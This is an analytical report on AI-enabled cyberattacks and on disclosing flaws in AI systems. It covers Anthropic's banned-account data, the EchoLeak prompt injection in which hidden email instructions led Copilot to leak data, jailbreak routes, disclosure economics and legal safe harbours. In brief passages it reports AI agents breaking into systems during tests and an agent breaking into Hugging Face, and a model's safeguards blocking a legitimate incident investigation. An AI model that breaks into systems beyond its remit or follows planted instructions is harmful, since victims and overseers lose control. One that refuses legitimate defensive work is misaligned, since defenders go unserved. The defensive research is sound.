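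Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the activity using ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. But the share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

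These figures describe how attackers used Claude against other computers. ATT&CK wasn't designed to record how someone got past a model's safeguards, so the figures can't show how many of the 832 accounts needed a jailbreak.

Skill seems to have made little difference to how many techniques attackers used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The company went further in a September 2026 report, which CyberScoop summarised as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The evidence for that claim is thinner, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they can show only what some criminals manage to do with AI.

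### Cheap models and resold access

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a different pattern on 24 November 2026. In its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated red-teaming tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers illegally sell access to a company's model through its API, the connection that other software uses to reach the model.

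The officials found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses in their victims' systems, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost than before. The tools generate a lot of network activity, which helps defenders notice them, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Some of these attackers do have to overcome a model's safeguards, but it isn't hard. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that older open models such as DeepSeek's have safeguards that are easy to get past. At worst, an attacker can start a new session and try again. Jailbreak tests measure this same advantage when they allow many tries per request. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it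 had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw.

Three weeks before the NCSC's statement, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise as quickly as the number of software vulnerabilities being found. Both reports can be right, because AI can assist a growing share of attacks even if the total number of attacks grows more slowly than the number of known vulnerabilities.

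### Beating a safeguard or avoiding it

People often describe all these cases as attackers "exploiting AI", but a better safeguard would stop only some of them.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker relies on | What a better safeguard in the model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a permitted ability, such as voice imitation | Victims who believe the result | Little, unless it also blocks many honest users |
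| Jailbreaks a company's model or lies to it | A weak point in the model or its filters | It could block the attack until someone finds a way round |
| Runs an open-weight model | Weak, missing or removable safeguards | Nothing in copies that people have already downloaded |
| Buys resold access to a company's model | Poor control over who uses an account | It could still refuse the request, but would not identify the buyer |
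| Plants instructions for a victim's assistant | A model that follows text it should only read | It could protect the victim directly |

An attacker who wants help writing malicious software can choose among several of these routes. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that real attackers take the easiest one that meets their goal. If a company makes its model ten times harder to jailbreak, misuse won't necessarily fall tenfold, because some attackers will give up but others will switch to a weaker open model that is good enough. The improvement still matters for tasks that only the best models can do.

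A person attacking someone else's assistant can't substitute a downloaded model without safeguards. If a company's staff use a particular assistant to read their email, a prompt injection has to work on that assistant. Knowing a specific product's weak points is therefore more useful to this attacker than to someone who only wants a model's help.

One well-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send a Copilot user an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

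Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published the details in June 2025, after the fix, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product had a serious vulnerability, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using it.

### How militaries study weak points

Armed forces want to know how AI fails so that they can judge whether to trust their own drones and sensors, and find ways to confuse the enemy's.

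Scharre (2023) tells a story about this in *Four Battlegrounds*. A team from DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines had to reach and touch the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so they avoided looking like that. Like the phishers, the Marines could guess what the system hadn't seen without needing gradients.

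*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2022) found that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI posed less risk in practice than academic work implied. The attacker would need a lot of knowledge of the system and a practical way to alter its input, and there were usually cheaper ways to hide an object.

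DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to replace such estimates with trials. It is building a red team to attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, with a focus on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team's methods include attacks on the model, physical tricks, electronic warfare and ordinary hacking.

Studying an opponent's AI is harder than studying one's own. An army can give its red team the parameters and training data of its own drone and let the team try thousands of attacks. It may have only a few sightings or a damaged example of an enemy's drone. It may also get few chances to use a trick in battle before the enemy notices and retrains the system. An army that finds a good trick therefore has a strong incentive to keep it secret, so the public record can't show how often such methods work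 in war.

States also use AI in military operations without attacking any AI system. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. This is misuse of a model's abilities, whatever the operators did to get past its safeguards.

### How defenders use the same knowledge

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' goals, the techniques they use for each goal, possible countermeasures, and case studies, some of which are research exercises and others crimes. In one of the crimes, two people in China defeated a face-recognition check on a government tax system. They bought photographs of real people, turned the photographs into videos, and used a phone they had modified to send the videos to the app as if they came from the phone's camera. This let them issue $77 million in fake invoices.

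A bank that checks its customers' faces can use the case to test whether its own app accepts video that didn't come from the phone's camera. This is more useful to the bank than a general warning that face recognition can fail. Before building a product, a company can use NIST's classification of attacks to work out which ones apply to it. If the company never gives outsiders access to its training data, it can spend less on defending against one kind of poisoning and more on defending against attacks that arrive in users' documents.

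Developers can also turn a repaired vulnerability into a regression test by running the old attack again whenever the system changes. A new version of an email assistant, for example, might bring back a weakness that an earlier version had fixed. The developer has to repeat each attack many times, because an attack that fails once may still succeed on another try. Passing the test shows that the old attack no longer works often, but not that the repair stops similar attacks, such as the later ring attacks on KataGo.

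Threat reports also inform defences. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic changed its filters to detect the activities it associated with the riskiest users. Security professionals routinely do some of the same things, so the company lets verified defenders continue work it would otherwise restrict. Anthropic also notes that companies and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which makes it hard to decide which ones to fix first.

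Defenders don't yet get the full benefit of automation. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that they can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent damages the victim's network by mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could cause the outage it is trying to prevent.

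### What the records miss

Attacks that nobody notices don't appear in any record, and they probably differ systematically from those that do. The NCSC's finding that automated attacks are noisy comes partly from attacks that victims noticed, so quieter ones may already exist. When an attack evades a detector, there is often no sign that anything went wrong. A bank may discover a fraud without learning that the thief jailbroke a chatbot to plan it.

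Better detection can produce even a large increase in recorded misuse. The rise in riskier accounts in Anthropic's data could have occurred with no change in attackers' behaviour if the company had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, compared with a low-risk one. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also see more attackers asking for help inside networks they have already entered. This is some evidence that attackers' behaviour has changed, but it comes from the same accounts.

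Incidents go through another round of selection when someone decides what to publish. Journalists may prefer to cover a fake video of a president rather than routine scams, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that media attention may have shaped their results. The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic banned and knew enough about to classify. Some recorded break-ins don't involve a malicious user, such as those that companies' own models carried out during tests in the summer of 2026. Combining these sources gives a longer list of incidents but not a rate, because nobody knows how many attacks each source missed or how many incidents appear twice.

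Companies also assess the misuse of their own models. Anthropic decided which accounts were malicious, designed the risk score and applied it. The score adds the threat from the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so an account can score highly even when nobody has identified a victim. This is sensible for choosing which accounts to investigate, but the score doesn't measure harm done. Outsiders can't check the scores without the conversations, which contain private information and sometimes dangerous instructions. A company also has reasons to publicise attacks it stopped and to say less about those that embarrassed it.

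Open-weight models leave the largest gap in the evidence. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, its maker can't read the conversations or ban the user. Investigators may later find traces on the victim's network, but these don't always reveal which model the attacker used or whether it still had any safeguards. If attackers continue to move from company services to open models, the companies' records could show less misuse even as total misuse grows.

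## When publishing a weakness helps attackers or defenders

A tester who finds a new jailbreak can publish it, tell only the company that makes the model, or tell nobody. Publishing informs both the people who would use the jailbreak and the people who would block it, so the right choice depends partly on which group can do more with the information.

### Secrecy in ciphers and elsewhere

Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule about ciphers, seems to favour openness. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the method. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

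The principle makes sense because some secrets are much easier to replace than others. If thousands of soldiers use a method, replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, but they can switch to a new key in minutes. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't rely on a chatbot filter that becomes useless once people learn how it works.

Kerckhoffs was advising designers, though. They can assume that the enemy knows the method without having to publish it, and his principle doesn't cover what to do with a flaw in a system that people already use. A language model's safeguards also have no obvious equivalent of a key, so when attackers learn which inputs get past them, the company has to retrain the model or change its filters.

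*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues information hazards, which are risks that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Pointing out something that is already public can create an attention hazard, because there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary benefits from learning which are the most promising.

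The exact text of a working jailbreak is a data hazard. The observation that a model will help with a forbidden project if someone splits it into innocent-looking tasks is an idea hazard. A paper that ranks ten well-known jailbreaks by success rate creates an attention hazard, even if nothing else in it is new. Leaving out the exact prompts therefore removes only the data hazard.

Trying to suppress information can also backfire, because an adversary may conclude that the secret is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom deliberately didn't weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so researchers can use his catalogue to identify possible harms but not to decide whether to publish.

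### Weighing the two sides

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 prompted them to write about AI research that people could misuse. In most of their examples, the weak point is in society. For instance, criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people trust a voice they recognise. Applying their questions to flaws in AI systems themselves extends their work.

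Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. If so, publishing it does less harm. They don't accept the argument, which researchers often make, that a team may as well publish because another team soon will. Every team could use the same excuse, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

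They then ask whether attackers can use the knowledge. An attacker has to find the publication, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which is much easier with a finished program than with a theoretical paper. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such filtered articles.

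Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight is most useful to strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups more, because strong ones could write their own after reading the paper. A trained model mainly helps groups that couldn't afford to train one.

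Defenders may also know about a weakness already, or be unable to use what they learn. For them, Shevlane and Dafoe add three questions:

- How many more people will work on a fix because of the publication?
- Does an effective fix exist?
- How hard is it to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

Locks can do badly on the last two questions. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but Blaze came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal.

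Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that the same conditions hold. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the bug completely, and many programs install it automatically. During the GPT-2 debate, people didn't check whether these conditions held for AI. Salesforce's chief scientist compared text generators to information security tools when he defended releasing one. A student who had helped to replicate GPT-2 criticised OpenAI for waiting several months, because people who report software bugs often wait only about one month.

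No software patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, so a publication that makes misuse worse might still be worthwhile for its benefits to science or public accountability.

### A bug and two jailbreaks

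The answers to these questions differ for three kinds of weakness. The first is an ordinary bug in a photo viewer that lets an attacker take over the computer with a doctored picture. The second is a prompt that gets a chatbot hosted on its maker's own servers to write malicious software. The third is the same prompt used on an open-weight model.

| Question | Software bug | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
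|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Quite possibly, since many people look for bugs | Quite possibly, since users share prompts | Quite possibly, and some won't need it |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once someone writes a tool | Easily, if they have the full prompt | Easily, if they have the full prompt |
| Who can work on a fix? | The vendor, and anyone if the code is public | Mainly the company | Anyone with suitable hardware |
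| Is there a complete fix? | Usually | Often only for known versions | Often only for known versions |
| How does the fix spread? | Users install an update | The company changes its servers | Each operator has to install it |

The photo viewer is the easiest case. If the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes when the patch is ready, most users get a complete fix. Those who ignore updates are worse off, because attackers now know what to try on them.

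Users of the hosted chatbot do not have to install a fix, so the company might block the prompt within a day. Publishing its exact wording after that adds little risk. But the block may fail against a slightly different prompt, as many defences have against adaptive attacks. An explanation of why the jailbreak works is therefore more useful to both sides than the wording, because it helps attackers write new versions and helps the company defend against more than one prompt. Other companies need the explanation too, since attacks that beat one model often work on others.

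Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may not help attackers much, although the case for silence looks strongest there because the maker can't repair copies that attackers have already downloaded. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether. Someone who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak, but it may still help people who can run the model but not modify it.

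A business that has built a product on the model has more to lose from a published jailbreak. Suppose a shop uses the model for customer service. An outsider can't remove the safeguards from the shop's copy, so a jailbreak may be the best way to get around them. The shop can install a filter or a newer version, but only if it hears about the problem. The maker often doesn't know who is running its model, so a private warning can't reach everyone. The lack of a central fix is therefore a reason to withhold the working prompt but publish a general warning.

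More reports don't always lead to more repairs, because maintainers have limited time to check reports and fix flaws. Happe and colleagues give the example of cURL, a free networking tool that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 its maintainers received a record number of security reports, many of them written by AI. The share of valid reports fell from its usual level of about 15% to 5%, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. Reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend several hours a day on good ones.

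### The cost of disclosure

Researchers have also tried to calculate when disclosure does more good than harm, mostly for software bugs. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it usually does. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a bug that nobody else seems to know about and reports it to the vendor, which releases a patch and an announcement together. Attackers learn about the bug from the announcement and break into computers whose owners haven't updated yet. The damage from these break-ins is C<sub>pub</sub>.

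If the researcher says nothing, there may never be any break-ins. But there is some probability p that an attacker will find the same bug. That attacker will exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub>, until the secret gets out and the public break-ins happen anyway. Reporting the bug lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

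If public exploitation would cause 100 units of harm and secret exploitation 20, p must be above 100/120, or 83%, for reporting the bug to reduce expected harm. The threshold is high because reporting makes public break-ins certain, while they might never happen if the bug goes unreported. If faster updates cut the public harm to 10, the threshold falls to 10/30, or 33%.

Rescorla estimated p, the chance that someone else will find the same bug, by asking whether programs were running out of bugs. The fewer bugs a program has left, the more likely two people searching it are to find the same one. Records of software vulnerabilities from 1997 to 2002 showed only weak signs of depletion. By the most optimistic estimate, half of a program's vulnerabilities were found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

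Even if attackers eventually found every bug, silence would delay the damage, and most people prefer a later cost to the same cost now. Rescorla therefore discounted future costs at 3% to 12% a year. In one model, reporting a bug then reduced the total cost only if the bug cost at least 12% to 52% more when an attacker discovered it than when a researcher did. Rescorla thought this unlikely, since attackers who secretly use a bug heavily tend to expose it.

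These results depend heavily on how often people rediscover bugs. On a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Later data partly supported Simon. Vulnerability hunters sometimes found the same bug independently, and the supply of bugs in one version of the operating system OpenBSD seemed to be shrinking, though models that assumed no depletion might also have fit those data.

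For jailbreaks, p is probably high, because many people try similar tricks on the same few models. Hosting a model also changes the other side of the inequality, because the company can fix a bug on its own servers without revealing it, and Rescorla noted that the calculation is different in such cases. Both points favour telling the company about a jailbreak, but they don't show that the public should be told too.

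Rescorla's argument covers only routine reports of familiar kinds of bug, not research into new classes of vulnerability, which could help defenders protect many systems at once. For example, it wouldn't apply to the first paper to describe prompt injection, but a report of the hundredth example would be much closer to what Rescorla had in mind.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reaches a related result using a game-theoretic model of software vendors, their users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can find unknown bugs with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, a hacker who would otherwise have given up can start from the published bug.

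### Deadlines and their effects

A researcher can also give the vendor time to fix a weakness before publishing it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how the length of this period affects the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. The vendor pays for the patch, while its customers suffer many of the break-ins, so without pressure the vendor may take too long. According to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the best deadline in the model is between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to finish a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

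A disclosure deadline works best when attackers don't yet know about the flaw and are unlikely to find it before the patch is ready. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers can study it to find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI makes all of these conditions less likely to hold. AI agents can find the same bug independently and cheaply, and the time from a patch to a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

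In Rescorla's terms, AI raises p by making it easier to search for weaknesses, which weakens the case for staying silent. But it also speeds up exploitation, which raises C<sub>pub</sub> and makes publication more harmful.

A deadline also needs a clear definition of a fix. The vendor of a photo viewer can usually show that a bug is gone, but a company could meet a deadline for fixing a jailbreak by blocking one prompt while hundreds of variations still work.

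Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description of a vulnerability is public, and increase dramatically once someone releases a tool for exploiting it. This supports publishing an explanation without working code. Separating the two is harder with jailbreaks, because the prompt that demonstrates the problem is often also the tool for exploiting it.

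The evidence that publication speeds up repairs is weaker. In 2004 Rescorla knew of no good data showing that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software, and he knew of some anecdotes in which it didn't. Computer owners do seem to update faster when attackers are exploiting a bug, as they did during the Code Red worm outbreak. OpenAI visibly responded to the leak of ChatGPT's training data only after researchers published their finding, but that is one case, and the company may already have been working on a repair.

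### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of a protected period to AI models that can find software bugs. In their game, an AI company decides how long defenders may use a new model before attackers get it. A defender then races to fix bugs before an attacker exploits them. The defender has to find a bug, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can find the bug and write a program to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch once it is released.

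Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model the player is using. A step with a chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 0.31 for finding a bug, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Releasing the patch always takes one week. For a single bug, the average times are therefore

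attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

If both sides have the new model, the attacker is usually ready first. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it takes them about 12 weeks to find the bug and write the exploit, and the defender can usually release a patch before then.

In the full game, the attack frequency was 0.34 when everyone got the new model at once, and 0.26 when the attacker stayed on the old one. A permanent restriction would cost the company money, so the researchers also calculated the best temporary one, which lasted 24 weeks and gave a frequency of 0.27. Making both sides equally more capable, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, increased attacks and left the defender only slightly better off.

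Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but their own estimates suggest this is only part of the reason. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same calculation gives about 39 weeks for the attacker and 35 for the defender, so the defender would usually finish first. The attacker becomes faster than the defender with later models because the models' estimated ability to write exploits grew faster than their ability to write and test patches. If a future model improved mainly at patching, giving it to everyone at once might do less harm.

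The figures are also much less certain than they look. Five copies of GPT-5.1, playing experts such as a malware engineer and a compliance officer, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the simulated experts' disagreements, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs. But copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so their disagreements probably understate the uncertainty. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a company, and they chose a value from the range in which a temporary restriction comes out best. The game is better evidence that a head start can help than that it should last 24 weeks.

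It also concerns bugs in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models, and a repair for a jailbreak would spread at a very different speed. The maker of a hosted model can protect every user at once, so warning it early is very useful if it can find a repair that works. Early warning can delay the harm from an attacker who has their own copy of an open-weight model, but can't prevent it.

Real defenders don't all get the same head start either. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, but a small software project may not get early access. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, according to Happe and colleagues. Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked this, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model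 instead.

### Whether attackers use published AI attacks

Publishing a weakness can help attackers only if they read about it or hear about it from someone who has. There is little direct evidence that they learn about attacks on AI this way.

Happe and colleagues cite a case in which someone used an open-source program for running AI hacking agents to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The attacker benefited from a program that others had published. But the program uses AI to attack ordinary computers, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when researchers publish a flaw in an AI model. Happe and colleagues add that developers of such a program can't follow the usual disclosure rules, because it has no particular target whose owner they could warn.

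In two more relevant cases, people used published attacks. The government-backed hackers in Google's report copied public jailbreaks and failed, while Go players, who were not criminals, succeeded with the ring attack.

A few cases can't show how often attackers copy published methods, or how much harm they cause by doing so. A company could learn more by counting how often a jailbreak appears in its records before and after publication. It would have to separate attackers from the researchers and curious users who also try the jailbreak, and it couldn't count anyone using it on a private copy of an open-weight model. To judge whether publication was a mistake, someone would also have to find out how many developers used the jailbreak to test and repair their own systems.

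## Rules for disclosing flaws in AI systems

A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to decide whom to tell first and when to tell everyone else. The usual practice for bugs in ordinary software is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first reports the bug to whoever can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed or fixed delay. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, advises vendors on how to receive such reports and publish the results.

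### The routine for software bugs

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a photo viewer. They confirm that it is real, record which versions have it and how to reproduce it, and send this privately to the vendor's security contact.

AISLE's *CNA Disclosure Policy* gives one security company's timetable for disclosing a bug. AISLE contacts the vendor on day 7 and expects an acknowledgement by day 14. If it can't find a contact, it may go through CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes reports between researchers and vendors. The vendor normally has 90 days from the first notice to fix the bug, and AISLE may extend this to 120 days if the problem is complex or the vendor is making progress. Before publication, AISLE gives the bug an identifier in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so everyone can refer to it the same way. It publishes an advisory on day 90, or earlier if the vendor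 agrees.

Organisations that receive reports make promises too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a report about its own systems within seven working days. It also promises to tell the reporter whether the report is valid, how severe the bug is and when to expect a fix.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, sets no fixed timetable for disclosure. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish, but it may publish without it if attackers are already using the bug or if the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently. Without a deadline, a cooperative vendor has as much time as it needs but less reason to hurry.

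### Why AI flaws don't fit the routine

The usual routine for disclosing software bugs relies on the vendor to reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. All three are harder with a language model. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in 2% of its answers to a certain question. If the company asks the question 20 times, it has a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and it may close the report. If it attempts a repair, it needs about 1,500 answers in a row without a dangerous dose to show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

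Knowing whom to tell about a flaw is also harder with AI systems than with ordinary software. A photo viewer usually has one vendor, but many companies may build products on the same AI model, often without telling the public which model they use. A flaw in one model is often present in others too. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed, but telling 20 companies makes a leak more likely.

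People may disagree about whether an AI system has a flaw. A photo viewer that lets a stranger take over the computer is clearly flawed, but a company might see a chatbot that flatters its users as friendly. Longpre and Appel note that developers who include AI in their bug bounties often pay only for security flaws, so there may be no channel for reporting flattery. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find AI flaws tend either to email the developer and hear nothing more or to shame the company on social media, neither of which ensures a fix.

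### A standard report and a coordination centre

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed adapting software's disclosure routine for AI. Its 34 authors came from computer science, law, policy and other fields, and had links to 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft.

Under one proposal, researchers would submit a standard flaw report. The report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. It also includes tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. For example, if a model gives a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers, a developer who knows that rate can tell that 20 tries aren't enough to rule the flaw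 out.

The form is difficult to design because the information a developer needs depends on the flaw, including whether it has already hurt someone and whether an attacker is involved. Longpre and colleagues also want the form to be quick to fill in. Measuring a failure rate takes time, so requiring it could discourage an ordinary user who has seen a chatbot give one alarming answer.

Developers should run a reporting programme and offer "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and keep talking to the company while it fixes the flaw. A simple email address doesn't support this well. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty platforms, were among the organisations linked to the paper and would gain business if companies followed this advice.

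The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle flaws that affect many companies. Researchers would send their reports to the center, which would pass them on to those affected, such as data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would set the delay before the public hears about a sensitive flaw and deal with requests for more time. Researchers would no longer have to work out who uses which model. But the center would also hold a collection of attacks that still work on many systems, so criminals and intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to break into it.

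### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers usually test a commercial model through an account, so they have to accept the company's terms of service. These may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which the company could interpret to include sending a chatbot thousands of test prompts. It could then sue the researcher or close the account.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for a safe harbour. The company publishes rules for testing, such as protecting users' privacy, and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. The promise should also rule out punitive account bans, since a ban can end a project without a lawsuit. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models needs a promise from each. The company also writes the rules, so it could protect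 very little research by making them narrow.

Copyright law is another possible obstacle in the United States. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. In October 2024 it refused one that would have let researchers bypass such measures to test AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar problems.

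The Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI security research from Section 1201 was less of a defeat than it sounds, because companies don't need copyright law to close a researcher's account. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, not to Section 1201. Another official, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the office also found too little evidence that Section 1201 had significantly deterred this kind of testing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had supported an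 exemption.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the US Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Researchers who only send prompts therefore have less to fear from this law than they had thought, but the clarification does not protect their accounts from suspension.

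Researchers also face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

State lawmakers have focused on developers. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI has a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. One, a Michigan bill, would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". It puts no duty on researchers, but it could lead developers to block them, since a researcher testing a system may send a model much the same requests as a criminal would.

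In Europe, the standard ETSI EN 304 223 makes managing vulnerabilities a basic expectation for AI systems in use. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* explains that the standard isn't a legal requirement, though it may influence auditors, buyers and regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but in rather general terms, and access to a model doesn't determine what an evaluator may publish about it.

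### Transluce's policy

Evaluators can also set their own rules. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two categories and sets a time limit for only one. The policy's first version took effect in August 2026.

The first category is security vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also be of real help to malicious people in causing harm soon, and have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Ordinary computer-security holes generally count. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards don't, but Transluce includes the most severe, such as those related to biological weapons or hacking, and universal jailbreaks.

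Universal jailbreaks fit Transluce's definition poorly, because they often have no known specific fix. If Transluce applied the definition strictly, jailbreaks that no one could fix would not qualify, and developers would lose the usual early warning about one of the worst kinds of flaw.

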